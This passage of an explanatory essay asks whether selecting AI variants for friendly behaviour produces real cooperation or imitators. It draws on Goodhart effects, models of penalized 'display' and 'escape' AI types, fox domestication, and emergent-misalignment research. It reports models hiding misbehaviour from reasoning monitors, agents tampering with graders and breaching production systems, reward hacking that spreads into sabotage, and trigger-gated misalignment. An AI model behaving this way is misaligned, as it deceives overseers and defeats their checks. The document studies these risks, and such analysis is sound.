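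Hendrycks's pessimism therefore requires more than an imperfect test. The test has to penalize friendliness, and appearance has to vary more than friendliness does. Both could be true of a test that rewards flattery.

If a developer averages four tests whose errors are independent, the spread of *A* halves from 2 to 1, and the winner's expected *G* goes back up from 1.1 to 1.8. But if the same charming manner raises the score on all four tests, averaging them doesn't help.

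### Rare and uneven errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it. In the *regressional* kind, as in the best-of-100 example, the measure is imperfect, so the winner is partly lucky. In the *extremal* kind, the measure tracks the goal at ordinary scores but not at very high ones. The *causal* kind comes from rewarding something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, friendly models may apologize more often, but rewarding apologies won't necessarily make models friendlier. In the *adversarial* kind, the agent being measured works to defeat the measure.

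Extremal failures can make a longer search worse than a shorter one. Suppose *G* and *A* have equal spreads, except that one variant in 200 exploits a flaw in the friendliness test that adds 10 points to its score, regardless of its real friendliness. If a developer tests 10 variants, probably none of them exploits the flaw, and the winner's expected *G* is 1.0. With 100 variants, it is 1.1. With 1,000, the winner almost certainly exploits the flaw, and its expected *G* is about 0.8, compared with 2.3 if the flaw didn't exist.

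An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors in a score are independent of the goal and have much heavier tails than it does, demanding ever higher scores eventually selects variants that are no better on average than the ones the developer started with. When the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, demanding higher scores improves the selected variants without limit, provided that the goal itself has no upper limit.

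Kwa and his coauthors mainly studied a common safeguard in training, which penalizes a model for drifting from its original behavior. They showed that under heavy-tailed error, a model can get enormous reward while barely drifting and without becoming any more useful. The two reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, which is mildly reassuring. But their guarantee of good results requires both light tails and independence between error and quality, and they doubted that this independence holds in practice.

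Errors that are larger for bad candidates than for good ones can do harm even without heavy tails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied the common practice of generating many answers to a problem and keeping the one a reward model rates highest. If wrong answers have a lower average score but a wider spread, generating more answers at first raises the chance of picking a correct one, then lowers it.

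The same reasoning applies to imitators. Suppose genuine cooperators score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while imitators score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, because some imitate badly and others superbly. Among five of each, the best cooperator's expected score is 2.2 and the best imitator's is 1.7. Among five hundred of each, the figures are 4.0 and 4.6. Yano and his coauthors give a formula for the number of candidates at which the advantage changes sides:

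$$n^\star = e^{\frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\mu/\Delta\sigma\right)^2}$$

Here Δ*μ* is the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and Δ*σ* is the gap between their standard deviations. The formula is only a rough guide. In this example it gives about 7 candidates, but the expected best scores cross at about 27 of each kind. It is unknown whether imitators' scores vary more than cooperators'.

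Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why an evaluator's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. Choosing the top scorer depends almost entirely on how reliable the highest scores are. With 100 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of the score distribution about 63 percent of the time. An evaluator could rank ordinary candidates well and still misjudge the top scorers. In one of their simulations, the evaluator ranked candidates correctly 83 percent of the time, yet choosing the top scorer from a large enough pool gave worse results than choosing from a smaller one.

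Their results on real data are more encouraging. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, searching too hard seldom made answers worse, and every such failure was in code generation. In a separate experiment on math problems, they showed a reward model only the answer, not the question. Accuracy then peaked when the model chose among 4 answers, down from 64, and at 256 answers it was 6 percentage points below that peak. The team could tell when the search had gone too far because these tasks all have answers that someone can check, but a developer selecting for friendliness has no such answers to check against.

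One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score, which *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested on models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, the top-scoring action was more often one whose score was too high. Drawing at random from the high scorers helped only modestly, because it also discards some of the useful information in the scores.

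Selection by users may be more prone to extreme errors than selection by developers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that when an algorithm changes its own environment, as a recommendation system does by creating habits in its users, the feedback could produce heavy-tailed gaps between test results and results in use. If so, maximizing the measure beyond some point would do harm.

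### Penalties and false accusations

Unlike the best-of-100 example, Lo and Zhao's model of penalties includes variants that try to beat the test. In it, people restrict the copying of AI instances they judge to be self-directed, for example by denying them computing power. A penalty *π* of 0.3 means that such an instance leaves 30 percent fewer successors. People misjudge a fraction *ε* of the instances that make no effort to mislead them.

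The model has four inherited types. *Self-directed* instances avoid the penalty only when people misjudge them. *Compliant* instances use a fraction *c* of their resources to serve people and incur the penalty only when people misjudge them. *Display* instances are also self-directed, but use a fraction *c*<sub>D</sub> to look aligned and always pass as aligned. *Escape* instances use a fraction *c*<sub>E</sub> to copy themselves through channels that people don't control. The table shows how many successors each type leaves, relative to a self-directed instance that incurs no penalty, when *c* = 0.10, *ε* = 0.10, *c*<sub>D</sub> = 0.15 and *c*<sub>E</sub> = 0.20.

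| Type | Formula | *π* = 0.1 | *π* = 0.3 | *π* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π* | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 1 − *c*<sub>D</sub> | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 1 − *c*<sub>E</sub> | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliance beats all three alternatives only when

$$\frac{c}{1-2\varepsilon+c\,\varepsilon} \;<\; \pi \;<\; \frac{\min(c_D,\,c_E)-c}{\varepsilon\,(1-c)}$$

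With these numbers, compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, the penalty is too weak to offset the disadvantage of complying, so self-direction wins. Above it, display wins because people wrongly penalize one compliant instance in ten. Compliant lineages therefore lose more as the penalty rises, while display lineages lose nothing.

The range of penalties that work depends heavily on the error rate. If people misjudge only 5 percent of instances, no penalty is too harsh. If they misjudge 30 percent, no penalty works, because the lower limit (0.23) is above the upper one (0.19). The effort required for display matters just as much. If it falls from 0.15 to 0.11, the range disappears even at the original error rate. More capable systems could probably imitate alignment with less effort, so a penalty that works on one generation of models could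 favor imitators in the next.

The upper limit also depends on the assumption that people never catch a display instance. If they caught one in ten, the same rate at which they wrongly accuse compliant instances, compliance would beat display at every penalty. Only escape could then beat compliance, and at a cost of 0.20 it would do worse than compliance even under the harshest penalty. A developer worried about display instances therefore gains more from learning to catch them than from increasing the penalty.

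Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which something like a display of cooperation appeared during training. Researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of giving it up. The penalty also made the written reasoning less reliable for detecting misbehavior.

If selection favors the appearance of cooperation while people control which AI variants are copied, almost the entire population may look aligned. When those controls end, self-directed behavior becomes visible across the population at the same time, even though no system has changed its plans or even had any.

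### When deception adds to capability

Harris reaches a similar conclusion in a model of self-designing AIs without penalties. A program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from genuine capability and what it gains from deceiving human evaluators. The two parts are inherited independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Harris proves that under certain conditions the population reaches the highest attainable level of both.

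In a small example, capability adds either 1 or 2 to a program's fitness, and deception adds either 0 or 0.5. The fittest program is both capable and deceptive, with a fitness of 2.5. An equally capable honest program has a fitness of 2, so if the two start out equally common, the deceptive one is about nine times as common after ten generations. Selecting harder for capability doesn't help, because deception adds the same amount whatever the program's capability.

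The proof needs two conditions. The first, which Harris calls *η-locking*, is that every program has at least some fixed probability *η* of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only identical copies. This preserves whatever fitness a lineage has reached. Without it, fitness may not rise at all, since each program might design a worse successor. The second condition is that fitness has an upper bound. Without one, a new program can be so successful that its descendants outnumber all earlier programs. Many of those descendants are failures, so low-fitness programs can keep making up a large part of the population.

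Developers do keep old versions of their models, which is roughly what locking requires. The assumption that deception and capability are independent is doubtful. If deceiving evaluators takes effort that would otherwise go into useful work, a program can't maximize both. Deception that adds 0.3 to fitness but reduces capability's contribution by 0.4 will die out. The theorem does show that if deception raises fitness, competition to be useful won't remove it, but it also assumes that deception raises fitness, which is the main point in dispute between Hendrycks and Boudry.

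Harris proposes using objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, to decide which programs reproduce, so that impressing a human judge brings no advantage. He concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the criteria, and argues only that selection would no longer favor deceiving people in particular.

That benefit is narrow. Ofria's test in Avida was fully automatic, yet his digital organisms still evolved to behave differently when he was measuring them. Language-model agents also attack automatic graders. Lo and Zhao report that in a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's production systems. An agent that corrupts its grader misleads any developer who relies on the grades, even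 if it has learned nothing about persuading people.

Objective criteria are also easiest to write for capability. Nobody has a computing task that measures whether a system would treat people well when no one is checking, so a developer who strictly followed Harris's advice would stop selecting for a cooperative disposition. The advice works best for narrow tools whose output a program can verify. Even for those tools, Harris warns that high average fitness doesn't guarantee safety, because a few bad programs could do unlimited harm.

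### Signals that are costly to fake

Biologists have long theorized about when a selector can trust what it sees. Animals often gain by exaggerating their strength, health or need, yet many of their signals are reliable. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are honest because they are wasteful, which he called the handicap principle. On this view, a peacock's tail is convincing because it is a burden that only a healthy male could survive. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which honest signals evolve if each increase in the signal harms low-quality males more than high-quality ones, and most biologists took this as proof that Zahavi was right.

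Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen's model does not support that principle, because the males in it don't waste anything. Each invests as much in the signal as benefits him given his condition, and a weak male invests less because the cost of investing more would outweigh the benefit. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that an honest signal can have no cost to the animal that gives it, or can even benefit it. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) write in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* that the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest.

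In the simplest case, a signal separates honest from dishonest senders when its benefit is greater than the cost of sending it honestly but less than the cost of faking it. Suppose a contract is worth 10 to any agent that wins it, and the client asks for a complete record of earlier work. An honest agent can supply one at a cost of 1. If a dishonest agent would have to spend 12 to invent a consistent record, only honest agents will apply. If better writing tools reduce that to 8, both kinds will apply, and the client can no longer use the record to tell them apart. Charging every applicant a fee could restore the separation, but only if faking a record still costs more than supplying a real one, as it does here.

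Penn and Számadó note that honesty can also come from differences in benefit. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one does, so begging may be worth the effort only to the hungry chick. Similarly, an unpaid trial that costs every agent 3 would deter a cheat that expects to earn only 2 before the client catches it, but not an honest agent that expects to earn 10. This works only if clients eventually catch cheats.

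Most of what makes a language model seem friendly is weak evidence of good motives, because a system with bad motives can produce a warm tone, an apology or a statement of good values about as easily as one with good motives. Results that a client can check are better evidence, because the easiest way to make a repair look correct is often to do it correctly. However, these results only show what the system did on that job. A system might do honest work for years because it has not yet had a profitable chance to cheat.

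Many profitable partnerships give each partner chances to cheat without getting caught. A purely self-interested person would cheat, so sensible people would refuse to work with them. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions solve this problem by committing people in advance. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating won't do it even when it is safe, and if others can see this, that person gains partners that a calculating person loses. The emotion has to show in ways that are hard to control, such as blushing, or calculating people would imitate it.

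Frank's argument is the best evolutionary case for expecting a real disposition to outcompete an imitation, but it applies poorly to AI systems that communicate in text. People blush involuntarily, whereas a language model produces an apology the same way it produces any other text, and developers train models directly on how people react to their words. An equivalent of blushing would have to be a sign that training had not shaped to please anyone. Signs inside the network might qualify, but only while developers avoid training against them, as the experiment with penalized reasoning shows.

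### Mimics and their numbers

Even good signals can be mimicked. Many harmless hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of wasps, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave the flies alone. This protection depends on how common the flies are, because if most striped insects were flies, birds would learn that stripes usually mean food. Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating a fly and loses 4 from biting a wasp. The bird benefits on average from attacking striped insects once more than 80 percent of them are flies, so the stripes protect the flies only below that level.

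Frank's account has the same limit. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, an honest person paired with a cheat earns nothing, and examining a partner closely enough to be sure costs 1. Someone who examines everyone and works only with honest people earns 3. Someone who trusts everyone earns, on average, 4 times the share of honest people, which is more than 3 once that share passes 75 percent. Above that level people stop checking and cheats spread again, so honesty and cheating persist together.

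The cost of checking gives some reason to expect imitators among AI systems to survive without taking over. If checking an agent costs a company $100 and hiring an imitator costs it $10,000, checking saves money whenever more than 1 percent of agents are imitators. Companies that follow this rule would keep imitators near 1 percent. If the company bears only a tenth of the damage and its customers bear the rest, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

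The comparison with hoverflies fails in two ways that favor the imitator. A bird knows at once when it has bitten a wasp, but a company may never learn that an agent deceived it, and selectors who don't notice their losses have no reason to start checking. Hoverflies also multiply slowly enough for birds to adjust, whereas a developer can release one model to millions of users in a day, so an imitator could become common before anyone has had a bad experience with it.

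## Whether selecting for friendly behavior changes the whole character

Imitators would be less of a worry if selecting for friendliness where people can check it also produced friendliness where they can't. Selection on one trait often changes others, which biologists call a *correlated response*. For example, when Pilgrim and colleagues' market charged agents for the length of their output, accuracy fell. The best-known experiment on how much selection for friendliness changes other traits is a fox-breeding program that began in Siberia in 1959.

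### Breeding foxes for tameness

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know why so many domestic animals have floppy ears, patchy coats and curled tails when their wild relatives don't. He suspected these traits were by-products of breeding for tameness. To test this, he took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred them for tameness alone.

His colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the breeding from the start. In *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), she explains that an experimenter tested the pups every month until they were six or seven months old, offering each one food by hand while trying to stroke it. Each pup took the test once in a cage and once loose in an enclosure, where it could go to the person or to other pups. At seven or eight months, the team sorted the foxes into three classes. Foxes that fled or bit went into Class III, those that put up with handling into Class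 II, and those that wagged their tails and whined at the experimenter into Class I. In the sixth generation, some pups began whimpering for attention and licking people, so the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite".

Elite foxes made up 2 percent of that sixth generation, according to Trut's memoir *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. The share rose to 18 percent by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by 1999, and was still about 70 percent in 2017. Selection was severe in the years before 1999, when usually no more than 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females bred. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) gives a simpler figure, the tamest 10 percent of each generation.

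The team compared the tame foxes with farm foxes not deliberately selected for behavior, and with a line it bred for aggression. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* explains that farmed foxes tend to become a little tamer even without deliberate selection, because fierce ones are hard to handle. So comparing the tame foxes with the aggressive line exaggerates the effect of breeding for tameness, and comparing them with the farm foxes probably understates it.

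The foxes got no training and had only brief contact with people, so they had little chance to learn friendliness. Trut also moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, using coat color to tell the pups apart after birth. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. When one aggressive female's tame foster pups ran to the cage door wagging their tails, she growled at them and threw them back in the nest.

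The foxes' friendliness carried over to settings where nobody had tested it. In 1974 Trut moved into a small house with an elite vixen called Pushinka, who was agitated for the first week but then lay at her feet and waited for her at the door. But one evening Pushinka charged at the night guard, barking like a guard dog. Tame pups also snarled fiercely at one another when they competed for a handler's attention. The breeding had made the foxes friendly toward people, but not gentle in general.

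A fox that was tame only during tests would have bred as well as one that was always tame. But selection on the farm didn't favor such a fox, because aggression between tests brought no extra offspring. Whenever customers pay for behavior that developers' tests penalize, AI systems are more like Ofria's digital organisms, which benefited from behaving differently during tests.

### What happened to the hormones

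The breeders did not select foxes for their hormone levels, so hormonal changes are better evidence than behavior that the breeding changed more than test scores. Corticosteroids, such as cortisol, are hormones that the adrenal glands release under stress. After 12 generations, resting levels in the tame foxes had dropped to slightly more than half those of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. The tame foxes' brains also contained more serotonin, which researchers think restrains aggression. Ordinary pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the tame pups began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to bond with people.

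Later studies agree more about how cortisol responds to stress than about its resting level. In *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes*, Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues (2026) shut eight females from each of the three groups in animal carriers for ten minutes. Cortisol rose in the aggressive and unselected foxes but not in the tame ones, whose level started lower. In *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis*, which used eleven foxes per group, stress raised cortisol in the tame foxes too, though by less than in the others. The tame foxes' resting level was lower than the aggressive foxes' but not significantly lower than the unselected foxes'.

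*Behavioural and physiological differences between silver foxes selected and not selected* compares cubs from the Siberian line with ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The Siberian cubs had less cortisol in their blood, and hybrids fell in between, as expected if the difference is inherited. But cortisol in urine didn't differ between the groups, possibly because people have to handle a fox to draw its blood, so a low blood reading may partly reflect less fear of people. The Siberian cubs also had less cortisol after an injection of ACTH, the hormone that makes the adrenal glands release it. Reduced fear can't easily explain that result, and the glands themselves seem to respond less. *Fear and Foxes* reports that tame foxes also have less ACTH in their blood.

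Selection on behavior therefore seems to have changed some of the physiology that produces it. A fox that merely held still for the experimenter would probably have had a normal stress response. The closest equivalent for AI would be a measurement of a model's internal activity that developers had not used to train or select the model.

### How selection on one trait moves another

Geneticists can predict how fast such changes should happen. If breeders select on a trait *X*, its average should change in each generation by

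$$R_X = i\,h_X^2\,\sigma_X$$

Here *i* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, in standard deviations, *h*<sub>X</sub><sup>2</sup> is the heritability (the share of the variation due to inherited differences), and *σ*<sub>X</sub> is the trait's standard deviation. Trut's team estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions to people. If the tamest 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females breed, *i* averages about 1.7, so tameness should rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Using Dugatkin's figure of 10 percent for the share of foxes that breed gives almost the same result. Ten generations at that rate would move the average by six standard deviations if the genetic variation lasted, so ordinary selection is enough to explain the speed of the foxes' transformation.

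The correlated response of a second trait *Y* is

$$CR_Y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_A\,\sigma_Y$$

The new term, *r*<sub>A</sub>, is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the same inherited differences affect both traits. Suppose *Y* is cortisol, its heritability is also 0.35, and its genetic correlation with tameness is −0.5. Breeding for tameness then lowers cortisol by 0.3 standard deviations per generation. If the correlation is only −0.1, cortisol falls by 0.06, and if the correlation is zero, cortisol won't respond however strictly people select for tameness.

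Two traits can be correlated because one gene affects both (pleiotropy) or because separate genes sit close together on a chromosome and are usually inherited together (linkage). Linkage tends to break down over the generations as chromosomes exchange pieces. Pleiotropy keeps traits together more reliably because this exchange can't separate the effects of a single gene.

A copied AI variant inherits everything, so both *h* terms equal 1 and the response is *i* × *r* × *σ*<sub>Y</sub>. Here *r* is the correlation across variants between the behavior the developer tests and some behavior nobody tests. Picking the best of a hundred variants gives an *i* of about 2.5. The untested behavior then improves by 2 standard deviations if *r* is 0.8 and by 0.5 if *r* is 0.2. If *r* is negative, choosing the friendliest variant makes the untested behavior worse.

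### The domestication syndrome and its critics

If tameness came with the same other traits in every species, that would be some reason to expect friendliness to come with other traits more generally. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, argue that it does. The *domestication syndrome* is a set of traits supposedly shared by domestic mammals and absent in their wild ancestors. It includes docility, white patches, floppy ears, shorter muzzles, smaller teeth and brains, and more frequent breeding.

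They trace this set of traits to the neural crest, a strip of cells along the back of the early embryo. These cells migrate through the body and form pigment cells, parts of the jaw and ears, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, among other things. On this account, breeding for tameness favors many gene variants that each slightly reduce the number of neural crest cells reaching their destinations. The animal then has weaker adrenal glands, which make it less fearful, and white fur where pigment cells failed to arrive.

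Some of the fox evidence fits the neural crest explanation well. Trut and a colleague found that the Star gene, which gives some tame foxes a white mark on the face, delays the embryo's future pigment cells by about two days. The link to cortisol is looser, because cortisol comes from the outer part of the adrenal glands, and neural crest cells influence that part but don't form it.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute the theory's main evidence. Belyaev's founding foxes descended from animals on fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s, although Wilkins and colleagues had described the founders as effectively wild. One promoter shipped 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. The Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings. Photographs from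 the 1920s show people hand-feeding and holding the foxes, and a later one shows a Canadian farm fox with white spots and a floppy ear. If these traits existed before Belyaev began, his selection can't have created them.

Selection for tameness could still have made these traits more common, so Lord and colleagues set three tests for any trait that supposedly belongs to the domestication syndrome. The trait must appear or spread rapidly when selection for tameness begins, it must be more common in the selected population, and tamer individuals within that population must be more likely to have it. They found no trait in the foxes that passed all three tests.

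| Trait | Tame line | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to rise | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues offer other explanations for the first two rows of their figures, which look like a real effect. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may just mean that a friendly fox is excited to see a person. The white patches could have spread by chance. In a closed population with an effective size of 50, the frequency of a gene variant that starts at 5 percent has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points after forty generations without selection. Trut's team reduced this risk by avoiding inbreeding and bringing in foxes from commercial farms, but couldn't remove it, and lack of money forced the team to cut the breeding herd from 700 to 100 in the late 1990s.

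Evidence from other species also gave little support to the domestication syndrome. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications that list its traits and found no trait that appeared on every list. Many of the traits, such as drooping ears in rabbits, are known mainly from modern breeds, which people developed long after domestication. They found good evidence of a smaller brain relative to body size only in pigs.

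The foxes' tameness is real despite the criticism. Kukekova (2012) had already accepted the Canadian origin, but noted that after a century of captivity most farm foxes still reacted to people with fear and aggression. Trut remembers the first ones as "fire-breathing dragons", though she had reported in 1999 that the founders came from farms and were tamer than wild foxes. The Canadian history does explain where the variation came from, since Belyaev's team was concentrating tendencies that some of the foxes already had.

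*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* also disputes the cause, attributing the shared traits to changes in reproduction under domestication. It notes that researchers use "tameness" to mean different things, including less aggression, less fear of people and a weaker response to stress in general. One older theory suggests that domestic animals are calmer partly because they see and hear less well, which would let them pass a handling test without being any friendlier.

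The newest fox data don't settle whether selecting for tameness changes other traits. Gulevich and colleagues found in 2026 that tamer foxes had lower blood glucose, but they calculated this correlation across the tame, aggressive and unselected groups together. Such a correlation would appear if the groups differed for any reason, including chance. To pass Lord and colleagues' third test, it would have to hold within the tame group. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* concludes from the Siberian line only that foxes bred to be less fearful cope better with people on farms.

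The fox experiments show that tameness responds quickly to selection and that the change is inherited. The change probably includes a weaker stress response. It is doubtful that tameness always brings the same set of other traits, so the experiments give no general reason to expect that one good trait will bring the rest. Finding out which traits accompany friendliness in AI systems requires studying those systems directly.

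### Bad habits that spread in language models

A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so training on one task can alter behavior on another, much as a pleiotropic gene alters several traits. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a case of this, which they named *emergent misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AIs should enslave humans and by giving dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 percent.

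The most informative result came from a control group in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the trained model stayed well behaved elsewhere. So the spread depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant, not on the code alone. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The resulting model was broadly misaligned only when the prompt contained that trigger, so a tester who didn't know it would have found nothing wrong.

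Researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the network's internal activity before and after such training and found a pattern that was also strongly active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave more, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, a model that learns to predict human writing also learns what kinds of people write it, and a few thousand examples of sabotage make it act like the kind of person who would sabotage code. The team could largely reverse the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred examples of good behavior.

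Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), asked why a model trained on bad examples in one subject doesn't learn to behave badly only in that subject. They trained models to give bad medical advice and found that they could confine the bad behavior to medicine only by adding a penalty for changing behavior on other subjects. Behaving badly in general fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the network than behaving badly only in medicine. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted toward general bad behavior.

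Those experiments used deliberately bad training data. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) comes closer to what selection might do by accident. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that they knew it could cheat on. One cheat made a program exit early and appear to pass. The model's scores on unrelated tests of misbehavior worsened at about the time it learned to cheat. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

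The team then gave the model ordinary safety training, which consisted mostly of chat. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. A developer who chose among variants by talking to them would have rated this one as friendly.

Inoculation prompting worked better. When the instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The reward and the cheats were the same in both cases, so the instruction had weakened the correlation between cheating and other misbehavior. A fox breeder has to accept the genetic correlations in the population, but an AI developer can sometimes change how a model's traits are correlated by changing what a behavior means in context.

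### Whether good habits spread as well

If cheating on tests can spread into sabotage, teaching a model to act well in one setting might improve its behavior in others. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it might misbehave. Training it on cases resembling that test improved its score but not its behavior in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to almost nothing, even though in the test the model faced the dilemma itself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

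The test-like cases failed, as would be expected if the model had learned to recognize a kind of scenario. Advice on varied human problems shares little with the test except the values involved, so a model can't do well on both by memorizing how one scenario looks. For selectors, this suggests that an improvement is better evidence of disposition when the training and the test share little besides those values.

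*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery, one fault at a time. The best methods also reduced the fault on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that an improvement in one trait can carry over to new situations, but not that training a model out of flattery also makes it less deceptive, which would have to be true if the traits came as a bundle.

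Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging about everyday practice. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. These claims deserve considerable weight because they concern training that a leading developer uses. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions.

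Bad behavior may appear to spread more easily than good behavior partly because of how people judge the results. Suppose that training in one setting moves behavior in other settings a fifth of the way toward the trained behavior. Training on sabotage would then raise misbehavior elsewhere from 0 to 20 percent, which people would call broad misalignment. With the same carryover, training on good conduct would reduce misbehavior elsewhere from 10 to 8 percent, and people would say it had hardly generalized.

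Training on bad behavior may also change a model's character more than training on routine good behavior does. One act of sabotage is much stronger evidence about someone's character than one correct answer, because honest people and careful frauds both give correct answers. If models draw similar inferences from their training examples, routine good behavior will have little effect on how they act elsewhere. Examples in which acting well requires sacrifice or explanation should have a larger effect. The success of the ethical advice fits that idea, though nobody has shown that this is why it worked.

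All these experiments changed a model by training it, and none selected the friendliest of many variants to produce new ones. They show that traits can be connected inside a network, but how selecting for friendliness changes other traits depends on how those traits correlate with friendliness across the variants a developer has. A developer could estimate that correlation by scoring fifty variants on the usual friendliness test and on an audit not used to make or choose them. The audit could include measurements of the internal activity that Lindsey's team now wants to monitor, much as the fox researchers measured cortisol.

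## What experiments with microbes show about cooperators and cheats

In most experiments on cooperation among microbes, the experimenters set the conditions, such as how the cells mix and how many reach the next supply of food, and then count the cooperators and cheats that remain. Unlike the Siberian team, which decided which foxes bred, they don't choose individual cells. Some bacteria go through about seven generations a day, so cooperation can spread or collapse within weeks.

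### Mats that cheats weaken

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria soon run short of oxygen in unshaken broth. Some mutants overproduce a sticky polymer that holds dividing cells together, and these cells form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Overproducing the polymer puts the cells at a disadvantage while resources are abundant. In 2003 two biologists found that during the first day, mat-formers had only 0.80 times the fitness of their free-floating ancestors. Even so, the descendants of a single mat-former can come to outnumber the ancestors, because the mat keeps them supplied with oxygen.

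The biologists then started cultures with only mat-formers. By the fifth day, some had evolved into mutants that no longer stuck together. These mutants are cheats, because inside a mat they get oxygen without making polymer. In cultures that began with equal numbers of mat-formers and cheats, cheats made up 24 percent of the cells in the mats by the third day. A mat with that many cheats collapsed under 79 milligrams of glass beads, while a mat without cheats held 432 milligrams. The mixed mats fell apart abruptly after the fourth day, while pure mats sank gradually as they grew too heavy.

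So selection within a mat favored cells that weakened it. The collapse didn't end cooperation for good, because new mat-formers evolved after each one.

### Who competes with whom

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules called siderophores that bind scarce iron. Any nearby cell can then take up the iron. Mutants that don't make the main siderophore outgrow producers when iron is plentiful. When iron is scarce, the mutants grow better among producers than alone.

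Relatedness and local competition usually increase together in nature. In 2004 biologists in Edinburgh and Bath separated their effects using producers and non-producers, or cheats. Each population consisted of twelve tubes, with producers and cheats equally common overall. For high relatedness, the team started each tube from a single clone, so producers shared iron only with other producers. For low relatedness, the team started each tube from two clones, at first one of each type.

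After a day's growth, the team started the next round in one of two ways. It made competition global by pooling all twelve tubes and picking colonies at random, so tubes that had grown well contributed more. For local competition, it took the same number of colonies from every tube, however well each had grown.

After six rounds, or about 42 generations, producers had done better under high relatedness and under global competition. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local. Together, these effects explained 94 percent of the variation in the share of producers. But producers became significantly more common in only one of the four treatments, while cheats did in two, and the fourth showed no clear change.

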